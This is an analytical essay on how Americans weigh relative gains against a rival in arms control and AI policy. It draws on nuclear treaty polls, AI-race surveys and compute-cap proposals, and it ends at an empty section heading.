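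In January 2026, a month before New START expired, a YouGov poll found that 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, supported capping the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports the poll but does not give the wording of the question. Its publisher, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is a nonprofit that campaigns for such limits.

Other surveys also find strong support for arms control. In *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019), 82% of registered voters favoured extending New START after being given a briefing and arguments from both sides. Researchers at the University of Oklahoma have for years asked people to rate arms treaties from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?*, Peach reports average support of between 5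 and 6 for a ban on nuclear tests and slightly above 5 for a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.

The public also favours limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation, found that 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty that would ban their development and set up an international agency to enforce the ban. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed. Support had fallen from 81% in 2024, a drop larger than the survey's three-point margin of error. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that support for continuing the American moratorium on nuclear tests also fell, from 87% in 2019 to 75% in 2024.

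### What Americans want when China is building

Americans gave much less peaceful answers to a different question. In March 2026, the polling company Verasight told 1,000 adults that many experts believe China is rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal and will have over 1,000 weapons by 2030. It then asked whether they supported expanding the American arsenal in response. According to Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026), 40% supported expansion, 32% opposed it, 20% were neutral, and the rest were unsure.

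Wanting a treaty with China is consistent with wanting more weapons if there is no treaty, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Verasight described a Chinese build-up to respondents and offered them no way to stop it.

It also had no comparison group that answered without reading about China, so we don't know how much the news affected the answers, though the effect may be small. If we score the answers from 1 to 5 and leave out people who were unsure, the average is about 3.1, just above neutral. Peach reports that Americans were just below neutral on spending more to develop new nuclear weapons in 2016, 2017 and 2022, when the question did not mention China.

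An older survey shows more directly how much Americans want to match a rival. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collected more than 500 American surveys on nuclear weapons and arms control. In one from June 1968, 63% thought a limited American system for shooting down missiles was desirable. If the Russians had an active programme of this kind, 80% of the same people would consider an American one desirable, and the share giving it the highest rating rose from 39% to 66%. Yet throughout the late 1960s, a majority also supported an agreement with Moscow to limit such systems.

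### What the popular treaties have in common

The proposals that win large majorities either set the same limit for both sides or do not state the limits. The table also includes a 2007 survey, cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, on cutting each arsenal to fewer than 400 active weapons.

| Proposal | Year | Americans in favour | Limit on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a nuclear treaty with China | 2023 | 88% | Not stated |
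| Negotiate a replacement for New START | 2023 | 84% to 88%, depending on party | Not stated |
| Extend New START | 2019 | 82% | Equal |
| Cap the US and Russian arsenals | 2026 | 91% | Not given in NTI's article |
| Ban lethal autonomous weapons | 2025 | 74% | Same ban for all members |
| Cut to fewer than 400 weapons each | 2007 | 59% | Equal |

Support for an equal treaty is weak evidence about k, the weight a person puts on the rival's gain. If a treaty makes each country safer by 10 units, an American values it at 10 − 10k, which is positive for any k below one. The polls therefore suggest that few Americans care only about the lead, but someone with a k of zero and someone with a k of 0.9 would both support the treaty. They would disagree about a treaty that gained the United States 10 units and China 30, which the first would value at 10 and the second at −17.

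When a question does not state the limits, respondents have to imagine them, and for China the possible limits vary widely. Kull and colleagues put the American arsenal at about 4,000 weapons in 2019. If China reaches 1,000, a freeze would preserve an American lead of four to one, while an equal ceiling of 1,000 would require the United States to give up three quarters of its weapons and China none. The 88% who favoured negotiating with China may have had either treaty in mind, and they could favour talks but still reject the result.

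### Reasons to oppose a treaty

Smetana and colleagues also asked which argument against talks was most compelling. The most common answer was that the other side would cheat, which 39% chose for China and 29% for Russia. Others chose the answer that the country did not deserve talks because of its behaviour (22% for each), or that the American government would negotiate bad terms (13% for China, 19% for Russia). Only about a tenth chose the answer closest to a wish for superiority, that no treaty should restrict the size of the American arsenal.

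The working paper is unclear about whether everyone answered this question or only the opponents of talks. If only opponents did, the tenth who wanted superiority make up about 1% of the public. The worry about cheating is also hard to classify. Cheating would make an equal treaty unequal, which would bother anyone who cares about relative gains. But someone with a k of zero would also object to disarming alone, because it could make the United States less safe.

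Many more people see some merit in superiority when they read an argument for it. Kull and colleagues gave respondents the argument that treaties "tie our hands" and stop the United States from using its technology to build a superior arsenal. Overall, 45% of respondents found it convincing, as did 58% of Republicans. Yet 83% later said the United States should continue to have arms control treaties with Russia, so at least 28% found the argument convincing and still supported treaties.

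The same thing happened with autonomous weapons. At least 60% were convinced by the argument that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons, so at least 34% both accepted that argument and favoured the ban. Their answers fit a small, positive k, which describes someone who minds a rival's advantage but still accepts the treaty. However, people can call an argument convincing without giving it much weight, and these respondents may simply have found the case for a treaty stronger.

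### Paying for parity, and giving up restraint for a lead

Two questions in the 2019 survey came closer to making people choose. The first was about what to do with America's ageing land-based missiles. Respondents read that the United States could get rid of them and either move their warheads to submarines and bombers or manage with fewer warheads. They also read that the Russians could still have 1,550 warheads.

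| Option | US warheads | Savings | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the land-based missiles | 1,550 | None | 32% | 41% | 24% |
| Phase them out and move the warheads | 1,550 | $120 billion | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| Phase them out and keep fewer warheads | 1,150 | $140 billion | 33% | 20% | 42% |

A third of voters were content with about three quarters of the Russian number. The 28% who chose to move the warheads gave up $20 billion in savings to keep another 400, or $50 million for each warhead. They paid to avoid falling behind, but none of the options changed what Russia had, so this isn't a costly relative-gains choice. They may also have thought that 1,550 warheads would deter an attack better than 1,150, whatever Russia's total. Since the American cut was unilateral, the choice does not show how people would react to the same numbers in a treaty.

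In the second question, Kull and colleagues asked people to imagine that new technology might let the United States build a weapon able to destroy more of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Testing it would break the moratorium on nuclear tests. Before reading this, 87% had approved of continuing the moratorium and 12% had disapproved. Afterwards, 56% wanted to keep to it and 42% wanted to test. Republicans favoured testing by 52% to 47%.

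About three in ten Americans thus supported restraint until it meant giving up a possible lead. Respondents also read an argument against testing, which was that other countries would start testing too and build up their arsenals. Since 72% found that argument convincing, at least 14% found it convincing and would have tested anyway. Some of them may have wanted the weapon for protection rather than for the lead, because it could reduce the number of missiles that reached American cities.

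### What if the treaty favours the other side?

No published experiment outside AI seems to have randomly varied the ratio of two countries' limits in an arms treaty, the rival's starting arsenal, or which side has to cut more. The nearest evidence is a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll on freezing the American and Soviet arsenals at their existing levels. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, 72% supported a freeze, but only 30% would if it gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

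That is a drop of 42 percentage points. In Yeung and Quek's trade experiment, support fell by 10.7 points when respondents read that China would gain more. The comparison fits the theory that relative gains matter more in security, but it probably exaggerates the difference. Yeung and Quek's respondents each read only one version of the deal. If respondents in the 1982 poll heard the two questions one after the other, the contrast would have drawn their attention to the Soviet advantage.

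Comparing trade with security also has a deeper problem. China's larger gain from a trade deal leaves the American gain intact, so objecting to that larger gain suggests a k above zero. In arms control, the gain is safety, which depends partly on the rival's strength. An American might think that an equal freeze would make the United States safer by 10, but that a freeze with a Soviet advantage would make it less safe by 5. That person would reject the second freeze even with a k of zero. A large drop in support when the rival gets an advantage therefore doesn't show that people weigh the rival's gains more heavily in security than in trade, because they may care only about their own safety and believe that the rival's advantage reduces it.

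The Reagan administration insisted that a freeze would favour the Soviets. Reagan told reporters in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", though The Texas Observer (1982) doubted he could justify the claim. If the public had believed him, they would have expected a freeze at existing levels to preserve a Soviet lead, and agreements of that kind are unpopular. Three years later, the administration was still arguing that a freeze would lock in an American disadvantage. But a poll in the Los Angeles Times (1985) found that Americans favoured a freeze by almost as wide a margin as they favoured cuts on both sides, which more than 80% supported. Respondents may not have believed the administration, or may not have connected its warnings with the freeze they were asked about.

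### SALT I and the demand for equality

The United States has accepted unequal limits on weapons before. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements known together as SALT I. A treaty set equal limits on missile defences. An interim agreement froze each country's offensive missiles for five years at roughly the number it had already built or started to build, which left the Soviet Union with more.

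| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |

Each country could reach its submarine maximum only by retiring older launchers, so the launcher totals came to 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both, so whether the deal favoured the Soviets depended on what one counted.

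Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, thought the launcher numbers were a dangerous precedent. He proposed amending Congress's resolution approving the interim agreement to ask the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35. The next treaty, SALT II, set the same overall ceiling for both countries in 1979, although the Senate never ratified it. New START also had equal limits.

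Jackson's amendment ruled out American inferiority but allowed American superiority. That one-sidedness resembles the "myopic fairness" that Brutger and Rathbun found in public attitudes toward trade. It could equally have come from a concern for power, since the United States had fewer launchers and would have gained from equality.

Polls from the period give little evidence of whether the public shared Jackson's objection. Graham concludes that SALT I was very popular across the political spectrum. In a November 1973 Harris poll, 76% favoured limiting the number of nuclear submarines each country had and 12% were opposed, but the question did not mention that the existing limits were 62 and 44. Pollsters seem to have asked about SALT I in the same general terms. Few people are likely to have known that its ceilings were unequal, since even during the fierce debate over missile defence in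 1969, only about 40% of Americans had heard of Nixon's programme and had an opinion on it.

### What leaders could change

People who know little about a treaty may take their opinion from an elite cue, a statement by a politician, party or expert. In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that arms control is so technical that the public relies on simple ways of framing it, so elite cues can sway its opinion. To test this, they surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, then ran an experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom on how elite cues affect support for arms control, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*.

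In their earlier paper on Americans, the same researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the fear of cheating. They cited the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which became a partisan issue. When Stanford University brought Americans together to discuss policy in 2019, 83% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans favoured rejoining that agreement. In the same year, Democrats and Republicans differed by one point on keeping arms treaties with Russia.

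Graham would doubt that leaders can move opinion very far. Across four decades of surveys, he found that public attitudes to arms control were fairly stable and did not follow shifts in elite opinion. On his account, Reagan won support for missile defence in the 1980s by talking about the part of the issue on which the public already agreed with him, without changing anyone's mind. Graham also thinks SALT I would have passed even without the conservatives whose support depended on Nixon having negotiated it. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) gives the messenger more importance, arguing that dovish presidents are less credible when they propose arms reductions but can overcome this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators.

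Even if Graham is right, an unequal treaty could lose support quickly. Most Americans in 1982 already disliked a rival's advantage, so opponents would only have to convince people that the treaty created one.

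## What do Americans say when AI safety is set against staying ahead of China?

In September 2026, leaders of American AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Reagan administration had made much the same argument against a nuclear freeze.

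Most Americans tell pollsters that it is important for the United States to lead in AI. But when asked to choose between careful development and staying ahead, most choose careful development.

### The wish to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives some of the strongest evidence that Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Asked how important it was, on a scale from 0 to 10, "that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use", 72% answered 6 or more and 37% answered 10. Asked how concerned they would be "if China was the world leader in AI development and use", 72% again answered 6 or more and 38% answered 10.

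RAND concludes that the public sees AI as a contest the United States must win, but respondents could rate something as important without giving anything up, and they could rate several things highly at once. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of the same respondents rated monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more, and 48% rated it at 10. So at least half of the sample must have rated both American leadership and oversight at 6 or more.

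The two leadership questions also measure partly different attitudes. Their correlation is 0.56, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. People who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China comes from a wider rivalry. If that is right, some of the wish for leadership is a wish for absolute gains.

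In other polls, the share of Americans who care about leading ranges from 43% to 79%. The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports the highest, from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to prohibit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, found 50% in a YouGov survey. Ortutay and Sanders report slightly under half in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

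| Date and sample | What people rated | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025, 2,000 adults | The US being the world leader in AI | 6 or more out of 10 | 72% |
| 2025, adults | The US having more advanced AI than other countries | Important | 79% |
| May 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Winning the AI race with China | Very or somewhat important | 50% |
| June 2026, 3,488 adults | The US being the world's leader in developing AI | Extremely or very important | 43% |
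| September 2026, 2,140 adults | Competing with China | Extremely or very important | Slightly under half |

Much of the difference between the polls' results comes from the answers they offered. Another 34% told Pew that leading was somewhat important, which brings its total to 77%, close to Gallup's. American Compass also let people say that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress, and 25% chose that answer. RAND and Pew didn't offer that option. Because the questions differ so much, the figures can't show whether the wish to lead grew or faded between 2025 and 2026.

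Pew found large differences by party and age. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 and over but 26% of those under 30.

### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Few Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% named China and 12% named the United States. Another 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to name China, by 43% to 30%.

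The gap nearly disappears when people rate each country separately. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), 1,068 adult citizens rated Chinese and American AI research in May 2026. The same share, 48%, called each country's research better than average or the best in the world, though twice as many called American research the best (12% against 6%). Someone who rates both countries as better than average may still think China is ahead, but only a question comparing the two would show this.

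This doubt about American superiority is not new. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, found that 52% rated Chinese AI research as above average or best in the world, compared with 46% for American research. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 22% thought the United States was falling behind other countries and 12% thought it was moving ahead.

The United States is far ahead in advanced chips, at least, as American Compass told its respondents. But people who believe China already leads don't think they are giving anything up when they agree to risk the American lead. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests an opposite effect, since Americans became less willing to trade with a country that was about to overtake theirs.

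### Choosing between caution and speed

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, in which about eight in ten voters favoured careful development. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked a harder question, which Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the largest majority, in September 2026. The table shows these results alongside a question from the Gallup survey, with the answer options paraphrased.

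| Date and sample | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
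| April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China potentially takes the lead | Not having stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| September 2026, adults | Make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |

Swartz does not say how large the Change Research majority was, but reports that more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

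Gallup also asked the same people both kinds of question. Since 80% would keep the rules and 79% thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries, at least 59% held both views. The Americans who care about safety and those who care about China therefore can't be two separate groups.

The cautious options were also easy to choose. The Fox News question offered only "careful" and "rapid", with no middle option for voters who wanted steady progress, and nothing in Balara's account suggests the careful option mentioned losing the race. Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned slower development but not China in the choice itself. Only Change Research presented losing the lead to China as a consequence of stricter rules, and it described that loss as a possibility.

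Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. One option was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

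People also support rules more readily than an outright halt. In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 48% agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Among Kamala Harris voters, 58% supported a pause and 28% wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered a choice of paces, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

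The same Politico poll is the best evidence of a limit to American caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes its finding that Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A voter can support rules and still believe that American companies will obey them and win. That is harder to believe of a slowdown, especially when the question mentions falling behind.

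### What happens when a pollster brings up China

The 2024 poll closest to an experiment comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or ones that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It asked them again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

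| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Develop as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 points |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% | +2 points |

Respondents' preference for limits over speed shrank from a 47-point lead to 17 points, so mentioning China seems to have had a strong effect. But half the respondents still wanted limits, and only 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home.

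A before-and-after question compares people with themselves, so unlike in a survey experiment, the two sets of answers can't differ because one group happened to contain more Republicans or more people who distrust China. But it has no control group. Some people change their answer whenever they're asked the same question twice, because they were unsure or have thought about it a little longer. Asking again right after a discussion of China also gives people a hint that the pollster expects a different answer. Other people repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect. We can't tell which tendency was stronger. A survey experiment with random assignment avoids both because each person answers only once.

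*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which all respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read a different short news article. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted an official of the National Security Council. Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

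Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and the military investment. Support for one barely predicted support for the other (the correlation was −0.05). The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either answer, which makes it less certain that the China argument itself caused the 14-point rise in the later poll. The comparison is imperfect, though, because attitudes to both AI and China had changed in between, and everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read about a race with China.

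Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war but did not have that effect. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, so even if no article had changed anyone's mind, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be roughly one in four.

The second statement is unusual because it explicitly mentions giving up American advantage in order to cooperate. But its examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, neither of which obviously requires the United States to give up much. People who agreed may have had a small sacrifice in mind.

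### Selling chips to China

Refusing to sell AI chips to China means giving up revenue so that China gets less computing power. So opinion on chip exports is the closest thing in AI polling to evidence on whether Americans would give up gains to keep China from gaining more.

American Compass commissioned its survey from YouGov in the first days of May 2026. Respondents read that the United States was far ahead in advanced AI chips, along with arguments for and against selling them to China. The argument for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the United States a strategic advantage. The argument against was that the United States should keep "the biggest possible lead" and that China would never let an American company control its market. Respondents chose between selling and prohibiting sales, then considered a compromise that would let China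 buy chips a year or two behind the best.

| Final choice | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit the sale of any AI chips | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| Sell only less advanced chips | 33% | 38% | 29% |

Only 9% of respondents would sell China the most advanced chips. This was the one survey question on which restrictions were popular across parties and generations.

We can't estimate k from this result, because the question didn't quantify the lost sales or the benefit of the chips to China. Respondents who believed the argument that China would shut American companies out anyway may have thought a ban would cost nothing. Others may have seen chip sales as a danger to the United States, which even a person with a k of zero would want to avoid.

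American Compass asked the 909 people who wanted some restriction which argument for it they found most compelling. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, 18% chose the risk that China would steal American technology and push American companies out, and 17% chose the race for the biggest possible lead. The remaining 21% thought none of the arguments was good. Among those who would sell older chips, 18% chose the lead. About 16% of the whole sample therefore found the lead the most compelling reason to hold chips back. Most supporters of restrictions were probably thinking about safety or theft instead.

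Many Americans who want to keep chips from China also want better relations with it. American Compass classified 39% of respondents as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Of these hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation at the coming summit in Beijing, and 24% wanted a hard line.

Other surveys suggest that Americans have a specific worry about AI, beyond general hostility to China. YouGov found that 53% of Americans opposed letting American companies share AI research with Chinese ones and 10% were in favour, while 39% favoured sharing medical research. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, the widest gap between the parties on any measure it tested.

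Singer (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Public Opinion and National Security*, concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country competes with an adversary over technology. The evidence comes from the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Israel, so the finding may not apply to Americans.

### Risking a lead and granting one

A voter can support stricter AI rules that might cost the United States its lead and still oppose a treaty that gives China more. Suppose that domestic rules would make the United States safer by 10 units but carry a one in four chance that China gains 30. Suppose also that a treaty would bring the United States the same 10 and China 30 for certain. In the formula from the first section, an American would value them as follows:

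Domestic rules: 10 − 0.25 × 30k = 10 − 7.5k

Treaty: 10 − 30k

Someone with a k of 0.5 values the rules at 6.25 and the treaty at −5. This person would be consistent in telling Change Research that they wanted stricter rules and then voting against the treaty. The one-in-four chance is invented, but respondents also have to make up a chance when they read that China could "potentially" take the lead. A respondent who thinks safety rules would not slow American companies at all would put it at zero.

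Past polls are consistent with this distinction. Support for limits on AI fell 16 points when America's New Majority Project raised the threat of China taking the lead. Support for the nuclear freeze fell 42 points in 1982 when pollsters said it would give the Soviets an advantage. The polls are decades apart and concern different technologies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In one respect, a treaty should be easier to accept than domestic rules, because it would also restrain China from building dangerous systems, which could make the United States safer. If the treaty brought the United States 20 instead of 10, its value would be 20 − 30k, and anyone with a k below two thirds would support it. That depends on China complying, but in the America's New Majority poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of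 Republicans and 66% of Democrats.

The surveys that seem to show support for international control of AI rarely specify a role for China. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who named an option chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the American government and private firms. With each extra point of worry, the odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" were about 14% higher, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership did not clearly change. A multinational partnership could consist entirely of American allies. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% chose working with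 a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, which TIME reported in 2024, offered voters an option that combined safety with American dominance. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building powerful AI. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option would restrain China without giving up the American lead, so we can't tell from its supporters' answers how they would judge an agreement that narrowed that lead.

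No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied whether China joins an AI treaty, pause or compute limit, whether it complies, or whether it gains more than the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, a conjoint experiment in which people judged regulatory proposals with randomly combined features. Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety over innovation, although the result in China could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). This does not show what Americans would choose if the innovation they gave up went to China.

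## What do the findings predict for a compute cap that leaves China relatively better off?

Nobody seems to have asked Americans about a compute cap that favours China, so we have to predict their answer from the experiments on trade and the polls on AI and arms control. The prediction depends first on what the cap limits, because the same rule can harm one country much more than the other.

### What the proposals would limit

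Most published proposals limit how much compute a developer may use to train a single AI system, and don't divide the world's chips between countries. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty in which every member bans AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to develop. Members would report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, but could own as many as they liked.

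*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same training limit in a much more detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which is over the limit, so leading developers in both countries would have to train smaller models than they already have.

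Countries could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States could still run far more AI than China, but American companies could no longer train larger models than Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

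Other parts of the draft would also help China or give it influence over American companies. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but most Americans in an American Compass survey said they would ban such sales to China. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The two governments would have equal vetoes, though the United States could use its veto to block exports of chip-making equipment to China.

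Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and sorted their measures into 34 kinds, none of which is a national quota of chips. Two of the eight, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, would allow limits on chip production. Under that draft, the United States and China could jointly limit yearly production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand the supply modestly, but it doesn't settle who would get the new chips. Some arms treaties have set national shares. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, allowed Japan three tons of the largest warships for every five it allowed the United States.

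A few proposals limit growth, or limit the United States first. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, suggests that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps immediately and that most other AI powers sign a treaty about a year later, so a cap would at first have bound American companies but not Chinese ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a more lopsided hypothetical case, in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, China threatens war if American development continues, and the two agree that China may check that the United States is going slowly. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic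 benefits.

### How much compute does each country have?

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. Capping both countries at China's level would require the United States to give up about 86% of its compute.

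Counting by owner makes the American lead look larger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. That count leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Google has 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million and China's recorded share is slightly over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including these raises China's share to 8% or 9%, with a range from 7% to 13%. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* uses a ratio of roughly 10 to 1.

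Without a cap, the American lead will probably widen. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

### Ratio or gap?

A cap can leave China relatively better off by one measure but not by another. The table uses round numbers, starting with 60 units of compute for the United States and 15 for China.

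| Cap | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60 | 15 | 45 | 4 to 1 |
| Both halve their compute | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 4 to 1 |
| United States stays at 60, China grows to 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Both may add 10 | 70 | 25 | 45 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Halving both countries' compute keeps the ratio of American to Chinese compute the same but halves the gap, so Americans who care more about the ratio will prefer it. Holding the United States at 60 while China doubles its compute halves the ratio but leaves a larger gap, so those who care more about the gap will prefer that. Only the equal ceiling eliminates the American lead on both measures.

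Policy writers disagree about which measure of the American lead matters. AI Frontiers recommends that policymakers manage the ratio, whereas CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes American policy as an attempt to widen the absolute gap. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, measures the lead in time and equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. If equal multiples of compute always give equal amounts of time, a 4 to 1 advantage gives a lead of 7 to 14 months and a 2 to 1 advantage gives 4 to 7 months. Measuring the lead in time therefore ranks the caps in the same order as the ratio does, but the conversion is based on both countries continuing to expand their compute.

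The formula from the first section (own gain minus k times the rival's gain) adds something that neither measure captures, which is the compute the United States itself gives up. If compute were all that mattered, an American would value the first two caps like this:

Halve both: −30 + 7.5k

Let China grow to 30: −15k

A person should prefer halving only if their k is above 1.33, meaning they would give up more than one unit of American compute to deny China one. Most people with a smaller k should prefer to let China grow, even if they dislike the shrinking ratio of American to Chinese compute. Voters could truthfully hear from supporters of halving that the United States would keep four times as much compute as China, and from opponents that it would lose half its lead. No experiment has tested which description Americans respond to.

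### How perceived danger changes the answer

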